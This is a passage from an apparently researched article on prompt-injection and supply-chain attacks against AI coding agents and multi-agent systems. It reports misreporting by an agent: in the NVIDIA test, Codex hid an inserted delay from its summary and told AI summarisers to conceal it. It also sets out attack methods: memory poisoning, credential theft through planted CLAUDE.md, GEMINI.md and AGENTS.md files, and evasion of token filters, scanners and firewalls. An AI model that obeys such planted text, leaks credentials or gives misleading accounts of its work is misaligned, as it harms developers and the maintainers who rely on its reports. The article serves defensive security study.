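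An attacker can get a false note into memory by hijacking the agent that writes to it. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* describes another researchers' test on a real product, in which Zenity used an email to inject instructions into ChatGPT. The attack gave access to a connected Google Drive account and planted "malicious memories" that could affect later sessions.

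In AgentCorruption, the stolen role let the researchers write directly to other agents' long-term memory, so they didn't need to persuade an agent to save anything. They added entries telling the agents to fetch an attacker-controlled web page before every answer and follow the instructions there. An attacker could then change every poisoned agent's instructions by editing that page. Cornelißen points out that the stolen credentials expire within hours but the entries stay. Cornelißen gives no figure for how often the agents followed the entries.

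When agents share a memory, one false note can affect several of them. Suppose ten agents use the same memory, each handles 50 sessions a day, and the program retrieves the false note in 2% of them. The note enters 10 × 50 × 0.02 = 10 sessions a day, or 300 in a month, although the attacker wrote it only once. If each agent had a separate memory, the same note would reach about one session a day. The model may ignore the note in some sessions, so these figures are upper limits on the number of sessions it affects.

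### Prompts that copy themselves

The ServiceNow ticket used a second agent to finish one task and then stopped. An attacker can also write a prompt that tells an agent to copy the prompt into its next message or shared document. An agent that reads the copy may do the same, so the prompt can spread without further work by the attacker. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) cites academic work on such "infection-style" attacks by Gu and colleagues (2024) and by Lee and Tiwari (2024).

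Whether the text spreads widely depends on two quantities. If each hijacked agent sends the text to *k* new agents, and each of them accepts it and passes it on with probability *q*, then one hijacked agent produces on average

*R* = *k* × *q*

more. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for diseases. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out, after reaching 1/(1 − *R*) agents on average, including the first. If it is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of new agents.

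| New agents contacted (*k*) | Chance that each passes it on (*q*) | *R* | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10% | 0.5 | Dies out after 2 agents on average |
| 5 | 30% | 1.5 | Can keep growing, but has about a 32% chance of dying out early |
| 2 | 30% | 0.6 | Dies out after 2.5 agents on average |

These values are illustrative. The last row shows that a company can stop an outbreak by letting each agent contact fewer others, without improving its models.

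For a self-copying prompt, *q* may be much lower than the success rate of an ordinary injection, because the agent has to both obey the text and reproduce it accurately enough for the next agent to obey it. An agent that summarises what it has read may leave out the instruction to copy. But if a company runs all its agents on one model, a text that works on the first is likely to work on many of the others.

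### Does dividing the work make agents safer?

A group of agents might be safer than one, because each additional agent could refuse a harmful task. Hagag and colleagues tested this in a laboratory study, which shows whether later agents would object to harmful work when it reached them. The attacker was a malicious user who openly asked for something harmful, so the results don't measure how well injected or self-copying prompts spread.

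The researchers tested a single agent, and groups of agents in 12 arrangements, on three existing sets of harmful tasks involving web browsing, writing code and operating a desktop computer. In a "star", a central agent plans the work and divides it among specialists. In a "chain", each agent passes its output to the next. In a "mesh", the agents exchange messages without a central agent. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed alone and in groups with four specialists.

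| Arrangement | Browsing (100 tasks) | Coding (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Across all the arrangements and task sets, the groups completed more harmful tasks than the single agent in 27 of 36 comparisons. For browsing, the largest increase came from a star with only two specialists, which completed 38% of the harmful tasks, 3.8 times the single agent's rate. A star with one agent to carry out the plan completed 5%, so adding a second agent didn't by itself make browsing less safe.

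Hagag and colleagues suggest that the specialists fail to refuse because they can't see the whole task. An agent told only to fill in a field or click a button has little reason to object. In a mesh, every agent sees the goal and can refuse it. The coding chain passed work from design to coding, review and testing, as a software team might. The researchers think this sequence made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

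The same explanation could apply to a hijacked agent that gives out work in small pieces, but the study didn't test that. It also left out guardrails and monitoring agents, which might have caught some of the harmful tasks.

Letting all the agents see the full history of the work didn't reliably reduce harm. The coding mesh completed fewer harmful tasks, down from 20.6% to 15%, but the coding star completed more, up from 17.5% to 23.8%. Hagag and colleagues call the desktop results the clearest sign that shared memory can make things worse, because the mesh's rate rose from 13.6% to 18.2%. But that is a rise from six to eight of 44 tasks, which could easily be chance. The coding changes come from 160 tasks but are only slightly larger, so chance could explain them too. The rates barely changed in browsing.

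GPT-4o is also an old model, and the choice of model mattered at least as much as how the agents were arranged. In browsing, using two specialists raised the rate from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% in any arrangement, and Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded 7%. In coding, GPT-5.4 completed no harmful tasks. But on desktop tasks, even the stronger models became more vulnerable when one agent simply delegated the work to another.

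## How do outsiders' instructions reach AI agents in build and review pipelines?

Outsiders' instructions reach these agents by two main routes. An attacker can write them in a pull request or an issue, and the workflow copies the text into the agent's prompt. The attacker can also put them in an instruction file inside the proposed code, and the agent loads that file as guidance from the project's owner, even though nobody has accepted the code. Isbarov and colleagues tested both attacks in real GitHub workflows. The instruction file worked against seven of the nine models, including several that refused the same request in a pull request description.

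### Text in the prompt and files in the code

A typical review workflow contains a prompt with blanks for a pull request's title and description. When someone opens a pull request, the workflow fills the blanks with whatever that person typed and passes the result to the model as part of the user's request. Newer models often refuse instructions inserted this way.

An instruction file takes a longer path:

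1. The outsider opens a pull request that adds or edits a file such as CLAUDE.md alongside an ordinary-looking code change.
2. The workflow's checkout step downloads the project as it would look if the maintainers had merged the change. This is a sensible way to test a change, but it also puts the outsider's file in the agent's working folder.
3. The agent's program finds a file with the name it expects and adds the contents to the context as project guidance, before the model has seen anything else from the pull request.
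4. The model reviews the change under rules written by the person who submitted it.

The instruction file carries more authority because the program running the model presents it as authoritative. Anthropic's Claude Code Action instructs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. Google's Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, and OpenAI's Codex searches the project's folders for AGENTS.md. The program gives an attacker's file the same label as one the owner wrote, so the model can only tell them apart by their contents. Training a model to refuse orders in a pull request's description doesn't change which files the program has already loaded.

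The companies can't simply remove the label either. A project needs a way to tell its agent which coding conventions to follow, and the agent would be much less useful if it could ignore them. But the program gives the same trust to a file from an unmerged contribution. The number of such files is also growing. Gemini CLI now loads custom commands from project files in another format, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues list these as other possible routes but didn't test them.

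### Credentials within the agent's reach

A hijacked reviewer can write a bad review, but it can also steal any credentials stored on the runner. GitHub's standard checkout step downloads the code and saves the job's GITHUB_TOKEN on the runner so that later git commands can use it without a new login. Isbarov and colleagues found the token in the project's git settings or in a temporary folder, depending on the workflow. It is stored in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse.

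The researchers found this only after three simpler attempts had failed. The runner's sandbox removed the token from the environment variables (named values a program passes to programs it starts) of the agent's commands and blocked connections to outside servers. But the agent could still read files in the project folder, and it could still post a review comment, which is its job. The researchers got past both restrictions by instructing it to look up a git setting and include the answer in its review.

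Extracting the key for Google's models required another method. Gemini CLI holds the key itself and strips it from the environment of any command it starts. But on Linux, a command can often read the environment of the program that started it, so a command could still get the key. None of the three Gemini models produced the key in any run when the researchers asked for it in a pull request's description, but all three produced it every time when the same instruction was in GEMINI.md. Because the request was identical, this is the clearest evidence in the study that the file's authority made the difference.

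The GITHUB_TOKEN expires with the job, so an attacker has to get it from the comment and use it while the job is still running, which a script might manage. The model key is useful for longer because it works until its owner cancels it. In both cases, the tests ended when the credential appeared where an outsider could read it, and none went on to publish a package.

### Eleven attacks on live workflows

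Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, a framework that creates a new public repository for each run, installs a workflow, submits a malicious contribution and lets GitHub execute the job. It then checks what happened and deletes the repository. They tested 11 named attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each attack five times against each model they tried it on.

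When an attack left a trace, such as a token in a comment, the framework looked for it through GitHub's own interface, which a hijacked model can't influence. Attacks meant to make a reviewer overlook a flaw left no trace, so a second model judged those reviews, and the researchers checked each reported verdict by hand.

Six of the 11 attacks are versions of two ideas, stealing a credential and getting a bad change past review, each written for three providers' instruction files. Pairing each attack with every workflow it suited gives 23 combinations, of which 15 worked.

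| Aim of the attack | Combinations tried | Worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Get a flawed change past the reviewer | 6 | 5 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's model bill | 4 | 4 |

A combination counts as working if it succeeded against at least one model. For example, the table includes the theft of a token through a description sent to Codex because GPT-4o mini complied, although GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 refused. So 15 out of 23 is a fair count of the openings in these workflows, but it doesn't mean that an attack has a 65% chance of success against an up-to-date agent.

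The attack on the reviewer's judgement needs no credentials or commands. The researchers submitted a module meant to protect a website against forged requests. It checked the visitor's token against a secret token using an ordinary comparison, which can stop at the first differing character. A guess with the right first character then takes slightly longer to reject, and an attacker who can measure the difference can work out the token one character at a time. For a token of 32 characters, each with 16 possible values, this takes at most 16 × 32 = 512 different guesses, plus many repeats to average out network delays, compared with up to 16³² guesses without the timing information.

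According to an accompanying CLAUDE.md, a separate security team reviewed such comparisons and the reviewer should leave them alone. Claude raised only minor points unrelated to security and reported that the code handled the comparison appropriately. When the researchers submitted the same code without the file, Claude flagged the flaw. Nothing in the first review would have shown a maintainer that anything was missing.

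The attack on private repositories worked only against a sample workflow for Cline, the coding assistant whose package attackers compromised in February 2026. Anyone could start the workflow by mentioning the assistant in a comment. The issue contained a request for a routine diagnosis, and the agent, running on GPT-4o mini, replied with a list of the owner's private repositories.

Running up the owner's bill worked against all four providers' agents, partly because the attack requires so little. The attacker fills the pull request description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asks for a long answer. The agent resubmits the whole conversation at each step, so the owner pays for the long description repeatedly. With Claude Opus 4.7, each pull request cost $1.11, or $0.32 if the model refused, so a hundred would cost between $32 and $111. That is a nuisance for most companies, but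 a volunteer paying for the agent himself might well turn it off.

### Which models followed the file

The next table leaves out the billing attack. It shows how many of the attacks available on each route worked against each model.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Instruction file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
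| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both file attacks, while older models in their families did not, so the choice of model can affect whether an attack works even when the program has labelled the file as trusted. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini in the test, followed the instructions in both. Isbarov and colleagues don't infer a trend from two attacks per model, which seems right, and a maintainer can't count on the next release to solve the problem.

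On GitHub, every attack either worked in all five runs against a given model or failed in all five. Such uniform results could have depended on the exact wording of each attack. To check, the researchers had another model rewrite two of the attacks ten times each and tested the new versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All ten rewritten instruction files worked, and all ten rewritten descriptions failed.

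The zeros in the table come from only five runs each, so they don't show that an attacker who keeps trying would fail. An attack that works 13% of the time would fail five times in a row about half the time. The researchers calculate that no successes in five runs is compatible with a success rate as high as 43.4%, and five successes with a rate as low as 56.6%.

The researchers also adapted two of the Claude attacks to GitLab, another code-hosting service, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, using workflows they wrote themselves. The attack through the instruction file worked in every run on both. The attack through the description failed on GitLab, as it had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face it obtained the token in all five runs and got a flawed change past the reviewer in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives a description as much authority as an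 instruction file, but they didn't look inside the agent.

### Could a stranger start these agents?

In the tests, an outsider's contribution starts the agent without anyone's approval. GitHub can require a maintainer to approve the run first, and declining prevents all of the attacks. An approved run proceeds exactly as it did in the tests, so the requirement helps only when the maintainer notices something wrong or doesn't trust the contributor.

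GitHub also withholds a repository's secrets by default from a pull request that comes from someone else's copy of the project. Google's published workflow uses the `pull_request` trigger, which follows this rule. Isbarov and colleagues changed it to `pull_request_target`, which makes the secrets available, because a project that wants automatic reviews of outsiders' work has to give the agent a model key somehow. Google documents this option with a security warning. The theft of the Gemini key would not work on a project that kept the original trigger.

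In *PromptPwnd*, Aikido's December 2025 report, Daelman explains that the Claude and Codex actions by default run only for people who can already write to the repository. A maintainer can turn this check off with one setting, and Daelman calls doing so extremely dangerous in Claude's case. The check is off in Anthropic's published example for sorting issues, which Isbarov and colleagues tested unmodified, presumably because members of the public need to be able to start an agent that sorts their bug reports.

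It is less clear how the Claude and Codex review tests got past these two defaults. Both reviewers ran on the ordinary trigger and need a paid model key, and the paper doesn't explain how they got the key when a stranger opened the pull request. If the test account had more access than a stranger would, the results still show how a reviewer treats a planted file, but not that any outsider could have started the review.

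Because projects can change these defaults, the September 2026 file counts don't show how many projects are exposed. The 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action come from projects that kept every default as well as projects that kept none. Novee Security, which attacked the same three agents in 2026, found over 100 public repositories with configurations similar to the ones it had exploited, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. That number is a minimum and covers only Novee's attacks, but it is closer to a count of exposed projects than the 30,300 is.

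### Three simulators and 69 attack channels

Researchers usually test prompt injection in a simulator, where the agent asks to run a command and the test program makes up a reply. This is quick and safe, but the reply is only as realistic as the simulator. Isbarov and colleagues compared three well-known simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with live runs of the same attacks. They combined ten attack tasks with five models and two jobs for the agent, and kept the 69 combinations that all three simulators could represent and that had a matching live result. In the live runs on GitHub, 14 of the 69 attacks succeeded.

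| Simulator | Live successes it predicted | Live failures it predicted | Overall agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 47 of 55 | 51 of 69 (73.9%) |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 55 of 55 | 55 of 69 (79.7%) |
| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 55 of 55 | 55 of 69 (79.7%) |

AgentDojo caught four of the 14 attacks that worked, and the other two caught none. Yet the other two agreed with the live results more often, because they predicted that all 69 attacks would fail and 55 did. Predicting failure every time scores 79.7% without running a test. AgentDojo scored lower because it also raised eight false alarms, which outnumbered the four attacks it caught.

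A fairer score gives equal weight to successful and failed attacks. AgentDojo was right about 28.6% of the successful attacks and 85.5% of the failed ones, an average of 57%. InjecAgent and ToolEmu were right about all of the failed attacks but none of the successful ones, an average of 50%, which is the same score as always writing "safe". By this measure AgentDojo is the best of the three, though not by much.

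The misses occurred because no checkout step had saved a token on the simulated machine. When a model obeyed the planted instruction and looked for the token, the simulator returned nothing and recorded the attack as a failure. On the real runner, the same command returned a working credential. The false alarms occurred because AgentDojo allowed the agent to read the token from an environment variable or send it to an outside server, while GitHub's sandbox blocked both.

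GitHub's rules about when a job starts can also block an attack that seems workable. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks, and one suggestion targeted an agent that repairs failed tests. The attacker would add a test whose error message contained instructions, and the agent would read them in the log. The attack worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account, and the agent moved a release label to code that nobody had reviewed. The workflow never started when the attack came from an outsider's account, because GitHub then leaves blank a field that the workflow checks before it runs. The researchers dropped the attack from their results.

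The choice of tasks partly explains the size of the gap. Six of the ten depended on files, credentials or trust settings that exist only on a real runner, so the simulators could hardly have predicted their outcomes correctly. Isbarov and colleagues say that the three simulators were never designed for pipelines and that one with a realistic runner would do better. The comparison is good evidence that a clean result in one of these simulators doesn't establish that a pipeline is safe, but it doesn't measure how often simulators are wrong about agents in general.

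### Attacks on the vendors' own agents

Security companies and independent researchers had been finding the same weakness in real products since at least 2025. Daelman's main example was the repository where Google develops Gemini CLI. An agent there sorted incoming issues, and Google had limited it to four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. The agent also had a model key, a Google Cloud token and a GITHUB_TOKEN. Daelman submitted an issue about a broken login button and included a passage presented as an additional GEMINI.md instruction. The agent followed it and wrote the credentials into the issue.

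Although the four commands looked harmless, they let the agent publish text by editing a public issue. Google's workflow also passed the stranger's text through environment variables, a standard protection that stops text from running as a command. This didn't prevent prompt injection, because the model still read the text.

Aikido tested on a private copy with dummy credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. The Google case is much stronger evidence than Aikido's claim that the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies. Aikido doesn't name the companies, sells a scanner for the problem, and acknowledges that only some of the workflows have a confirmed entry point for attackers.

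In April 2026 Aonan Guan, a security engineer, published attacks on three agents under the name "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that two Johns Hopkins researchers, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, assisted him. The name is a pun on the "command and control" servers from which attackers usually direct malware. These attacks need no such server because the attacker submits instructions and collects the stolen credentials through GitHub.

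Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review put the title of a pull request directly into its prompt. A malicious title got it to list the runner's processes along with their credentials, and it posted the result as a security finding. Guan's group used an issue title and a series of comments to obtain the model key from Gemini CLI Action.

GitHub's Copilot agent was harder, because GitHub had added three protections outside the model. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), which reproduces Guan's own account, describes how he got past each:

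- A filter removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell commands. The programs running alongside the shell still had them, and a shell command could read those programs' environments.
- A scanner searched the agent's work for strings that look like GitHub tokens. Encoding the output changed how the tokens looked.
- A firewall allowed connections only to approved sites. GitHub was one of them, and the agent sent the encoded credentials there as part of an ordinary pull request.

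Someone on the victim's side still had to assign the issue to Copilot. Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display, so that person would have seen only a routine debugging request, while the agent received the full text.

The companies' fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, said the action was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and blocked the one command Guan had used to list processes. Guan pointed out that other commands can read the same information, though he didn't attempt a complete new attack. According to SecurityWeek, Google added warnings to the agent's prompt but didn't change its tools. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it, paid Guan $500 and called the problem an architectural limitation. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*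 found that none of the three had published an advisory, so users of older versions might not have known they were at risk.

Elad Meged of Novee presented further attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He attacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own repositories, starting each attack from a public issue. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that all three tools ran in their default configurations, so the attacks are hard to attribute to customers' carelessness.

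*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes how Meged found a new flaw in Claude Code each time Anthropic fixed the last one. Anthropic ran shell commands through 23 safety checks, but these treated one option of a git command as harmless text when git would run it as a program. After Anthropic took away the shell, Meged got secrets out through data-reading commands that the agent could use without approval, and later through the public download counters on Hugging Face. The agent only had to download files from a repository he controlled. Its choice of files encoded the secret, which he could then read from the counters.

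Isbarov and colleagues also exploited the Gemini flaw, in which a command reads the key from the program that started it. Google had already published an advisory on 24 April, and OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 10.0, the maximum. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* explains that earlier versions, when run unattended, automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it. Google changed this behaviour even though the change could break customers' existing workflows. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208* adds that the action runs the latest version by default, so the projects most likely to have stayed exposed are those set to use a specific older version, as many developers do for reliability. The entry credits Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, who also reported the issue.

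OpenAI's case combines the two routes. A workflow in its repository used Codex to find duplicate issues in two passes that shared a working folder. An attacker's issue caused the first pass to write an AGENTS.md file, which the second pass, running with more privileges, loaded as trusted guidance. The attacker didn't have to submit any code, so inspecting every pull request for such files would have missed the attack. OpenAI split the workflow into separate jobs so that the second pass no longer inherits files from the first.

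Witts says the vendors have patched everything Meged reported. Those fixes may not last, since Meged found two more ways in after Anthropic's earlier patches. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. Isbarov and colleagues' issue-based attacks on Anthropic's triage example failed against all three Claude models, but Meged succeeded in Anthropic's own repository with a different attack.

### When an attacker's text poses as a trusted record

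Most defences against prompt injection try to stop a model from treating data as an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that bypass these defences by giving the model false data without changing its instructions.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to apply whatever fix the maintainer recommended in a GitHub issue. GitHub's reply to the agent lists each comment's author and text. The agent has good reason to trust the author's name, because GitHub supplies it, but anybody can write the text. An attacker posts a comment containing punctuation and field names that look like the end of that comment and the start of another by the maintainer. If the model reads it that way, it follows the developer's instruction by applying the attacker's fix.

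Choi and colleagues set out the difference in symbols. Write *I* for the instructions, *T* for the trusted data, *U* for the untrusted data and *A* for the text the attacker adds to *U*. In ordinary instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if *A* belonged to the instructions:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

In agent data injection, it behaves almost as if *A* belonged to the trusted data:

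LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

A defence that keeps *A* out of *I* can work perfectly and still not prevent the second case.

The trick resembles SQL injection. A database engine follows exact rules, so a programmer can make an attacker's quotation mark harmless by putting a backslash in front of it. But a language model estimates where a field ends from how the text looks, and Choi and colleagues found that it may treat even a quotation mark with a backslash as a real boundary. The attacker only needs to know roughly what format the agent uses.

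Forged records in JSON, a common data format, succeeded between 31.3% and 43.3% of the time across six models. Against the strongest agent defences the researchers tried, ordinary instruction injection worked in at most 0.7% of cases, while data injection worked in up to 50%. The researchers also demonstrated attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a comment that appeared to come from a maintainer led the agent to run malicious commands. In another, a pull request contained a fake tool result indicating that the agent had already inspected the code, and the agent merged the change without reading it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

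If a pipeline's prompt tells the agent to obey maintainers and ignore everyone else, that rule depends on the model reading the author's name correctly in text that a stranger helped to write. If the workflow instead checks the author's account before starting the agent, a forged name inside a comment can't affect the check, because no model is involved. But when a maintainer starts the agent on an issue that strangers have commented on, the strangers' comments still enter the model's context.

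## How can a coding agent on a developer's computer be turned against its user?

An attacker can turn a coding agent against its user by planting instructions or code in something the agent uses, such as a shared rule file, a project's setup notes, a plugin or an error message. The agent then runs the attacker's commands with the developer's access. Unlike an unattended pipeline, a workstation usually has someone present who can refuse a command. But many developers let the agent run commands without asking, and a harmful command can look like routine work.

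### The developer's access and approval

A pipeline agent works on a temporary machine with a short-lived token, while a coding agent on a workstation runs under the developer's account. The workstation agent can open the developer's files, use services where the developer is logged in and read keys that may stay valid for months. Its changes to the machine also persist after the session ends.

Coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command or edit a file. Developers can usually approve certain commands in advance or turn off the requests, and many do because answering them slows the work down.

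Vendors rely on these requests for approval when they decide what counts as a flaw. OX Security reported that Anthropic's code for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) would run any command supplied to start an MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability, because the user must first approve a change to a file. That answer is reasonable only if the user sees the request and can tell what the change will do.

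### Shared rule files

Developers often download rule files that tell an agent which coding conventions to follow. A developer can therefore install a malicious instruction file on their own workstation, whereas in a pipeline the danger is an instruction file in an unmerged contribution.

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the risk with a test framework called AIShellJack. They wrote 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK and inserted them into five rule files from a popular online collection. For each test, they loaded a poisoned file and a matching project into an editor, had the editor refactor the code and recorded the commands it ran. When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. They compared editors and models on one TypeScript project.

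| Editor | Model | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The paper also gives 73.9% for Cursor with Gemini. By either figure, the same model was far easier to hijack in Cursor than in Copilot, so the program around the model made a large difference.

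An attack counted as successful if the editor ran a command that matched part of the planted task. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 89.6% of the successes had carried out the whole action. If that share also applies to Cursor's highest score, about 75% of the attempted attacks behind that score did everything the attacker wanted.

Success depended heavily on the attack's wording. In a smaller test of 20 attacks, 17 worked when a heading presented the task as compulsory, but none worked when the text described it only as being for debugging. The developer's request mattered much less. For each of five requests, including one to rewrite the project's README file, 15 to 19 of the 20 attacks worked.

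The agents also adapted to what they found. When a planted instruction asked for cloud credentials, Cursor first searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the users' home folders. An attacker using an ordinary script would have had to plan for that change.

Liu and colleagues let both editors run every command without approval, ran each test only once, and used models from 2025. Their later article, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), repeats the original rates without new tests.

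In the closest newer test, *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini carried out malicious instructions planted in a debugging document in 4 of 45 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 1 of 45. But an agent may treat a document as less authoritative than a rule file, and some newer models still followed planted instruction files in the GitHub pipeline tests. The 84% figure describes Cursor in 2025. The rate for a current agent could be much lower or still high, depending on the model.

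### A repository with no payload in it

In June 2026, two researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's network for finding security flaws, showed that an attacker could take over a workstation through a project's setup instructions. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe a developer who downloads an unfamiliar project and asks Claude Code to get it running. The attack then proceeds in four steps:

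1. Claude Code reads the setup notes, installs the required packages and tries to use the program.
2. The program stops with an error saying that it needs initialising, and gives the command for doing so.
3. Claude Code runs that command, which starts a setup script.
4. The script looks up a setting in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses, where the attacker has stored a command. The script runs the command, which connects the developer's computer to the attacker's server.

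The attacker can now run commands as the developer. The developer sees only messages saying that the project is initialising and the environment is ready. The attacker can change the command the script runs at any time by editing the DNS record, without modifying the repository.

Hall and Engelbrecht say that the repository contained no malicious code. It did contain a script that fetched text from the internet and executed it, which a careful reviewer should question. The final command wasn't in the repository, so a scanner looking for it would have found nothing. The attack would also work on a person who followed the setup notes without reading the script. The agent makes it more likely that the script will run unread, because it treats the error as routine and fixes it before the developer has looked at anything.

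The demonstration shows the attack is possible, but the researchers give no success rate. They recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including anything its scripts fetch, as Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* also reports. That would help, but an attacker could serve one DNS record during the check and another when the script runs.

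### Dependencies and cloud workspaces

Most programs rely on packages written by other people. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows how a malicious package can redirect an agent. The company's security testers gave OpenAI's Codex a small program that used a package they had written, and asked it to change a greeting. Codex ran in a container (an isolated environment) without internet access.

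When the library ran, it checked for a setting found in Codex's containers. It then wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions for Codex to ignore the developer's request, add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of its summary. Codex followed these instructions and also added a comment asking any AI that summarised the change not to mention the delay.

According to an AI-generated summary published with NVIDIA's article, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack added little risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. This is largely right for a workstation, because a malicious library already running there can steal keys or edit source files without using an agent.

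The reply is weaker for an isolated container. The library couldn't send anything over the internet, but Codex's work would leave the container as a pull request. The library could have edited the source code directly, but Codex could fit the change to code the attacker had never seen and describe it misleadingly. A reviewer might trust that description because it came from the developer's own tool. The deception would probably have failed in this test, because the developer had asked for a new greeting and the planted file contained an instruction not to provide one.

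Orca Security, which ran the cloud-tag test, found an attack it named RoguePilot, which didn't require a compromised package. GitHub Codespaces gives developers ready-made workspaces in the cloud, which they can open directly from an issue. When a developer did this, Copilot received the issue's description as a prompt, so an attacker could put instructions there in a hidden comment.

In Orca's demonstration, the instructions led Copilot to open a prepared pull request containing a link to the file that held the workspace's GITHUB_TOKEN. Copilot read the token and put it into a web address in a new file. The editor automatically contacted that address, sending the token to Orca's server. With the token, an attacker could have taken over the repository. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed the flaw after Orca reported it.

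RoguePilot resembles the pipeline attacks in that a stranger's issue supplies the instructions. But a developer has to open the workspace, which seems no riskier than reading the issue.

### Plugins that change after review

A plugin can be safe when a developer installs it and become malicious later. To prevent this, a marketplace can pin the plugin, which means tying it to one reviewed version. Git, which stores the code, identifies each version by a hash, a 40-character string calculated from its contents. If the code changes, the hash changes too.

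In September 2026 the security company AIR published *Plugin4Shell*, which describes a way to silently swap a trusted plugin in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that the agents asked git for the reviewed version of a plugin but didn't check which version they had received.

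In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit this by creating a branch (a separate line of development) named after the reviewed version's hash. Git could then supply the branch's code instead of the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a related flaw in how it fetched code. An agent could have prevented the swap by checking that the hash of the code it received matched the one it had requested.

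The attack requires no action from the developer. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the malicious version can arrive when the marketplace approves a new release. The attack also works without a model processing the attacker's text, so it is an ordinary software flaw rather than prompt injection.

The attack also needs a code-hosting service that allows such a branch name. Bitbucket and privately run git servers do, but GitHub doesn't. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub pointed this out in its reply, and the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. AIR's claim of "millions of agents affected" therefore reflects how widely people use the agents more than how many have a plugin that an attacker could swap this way.

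Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. When Help Net Security reported on the flaw, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google had decided to retire Gemini CLI without patching it.

An attacker still has to control a plugin that people use. AIR, which sells protection against malicious add-ons, has some evidence that this is feasible. It earlier published a plugin that reached more than 26,000 agents before being removed. It also found 925 skills, which are packaged instructions for agents, that had been taken from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents. These figures show how far an add-on can spread, but they don't count victims of Plugin4Shell.

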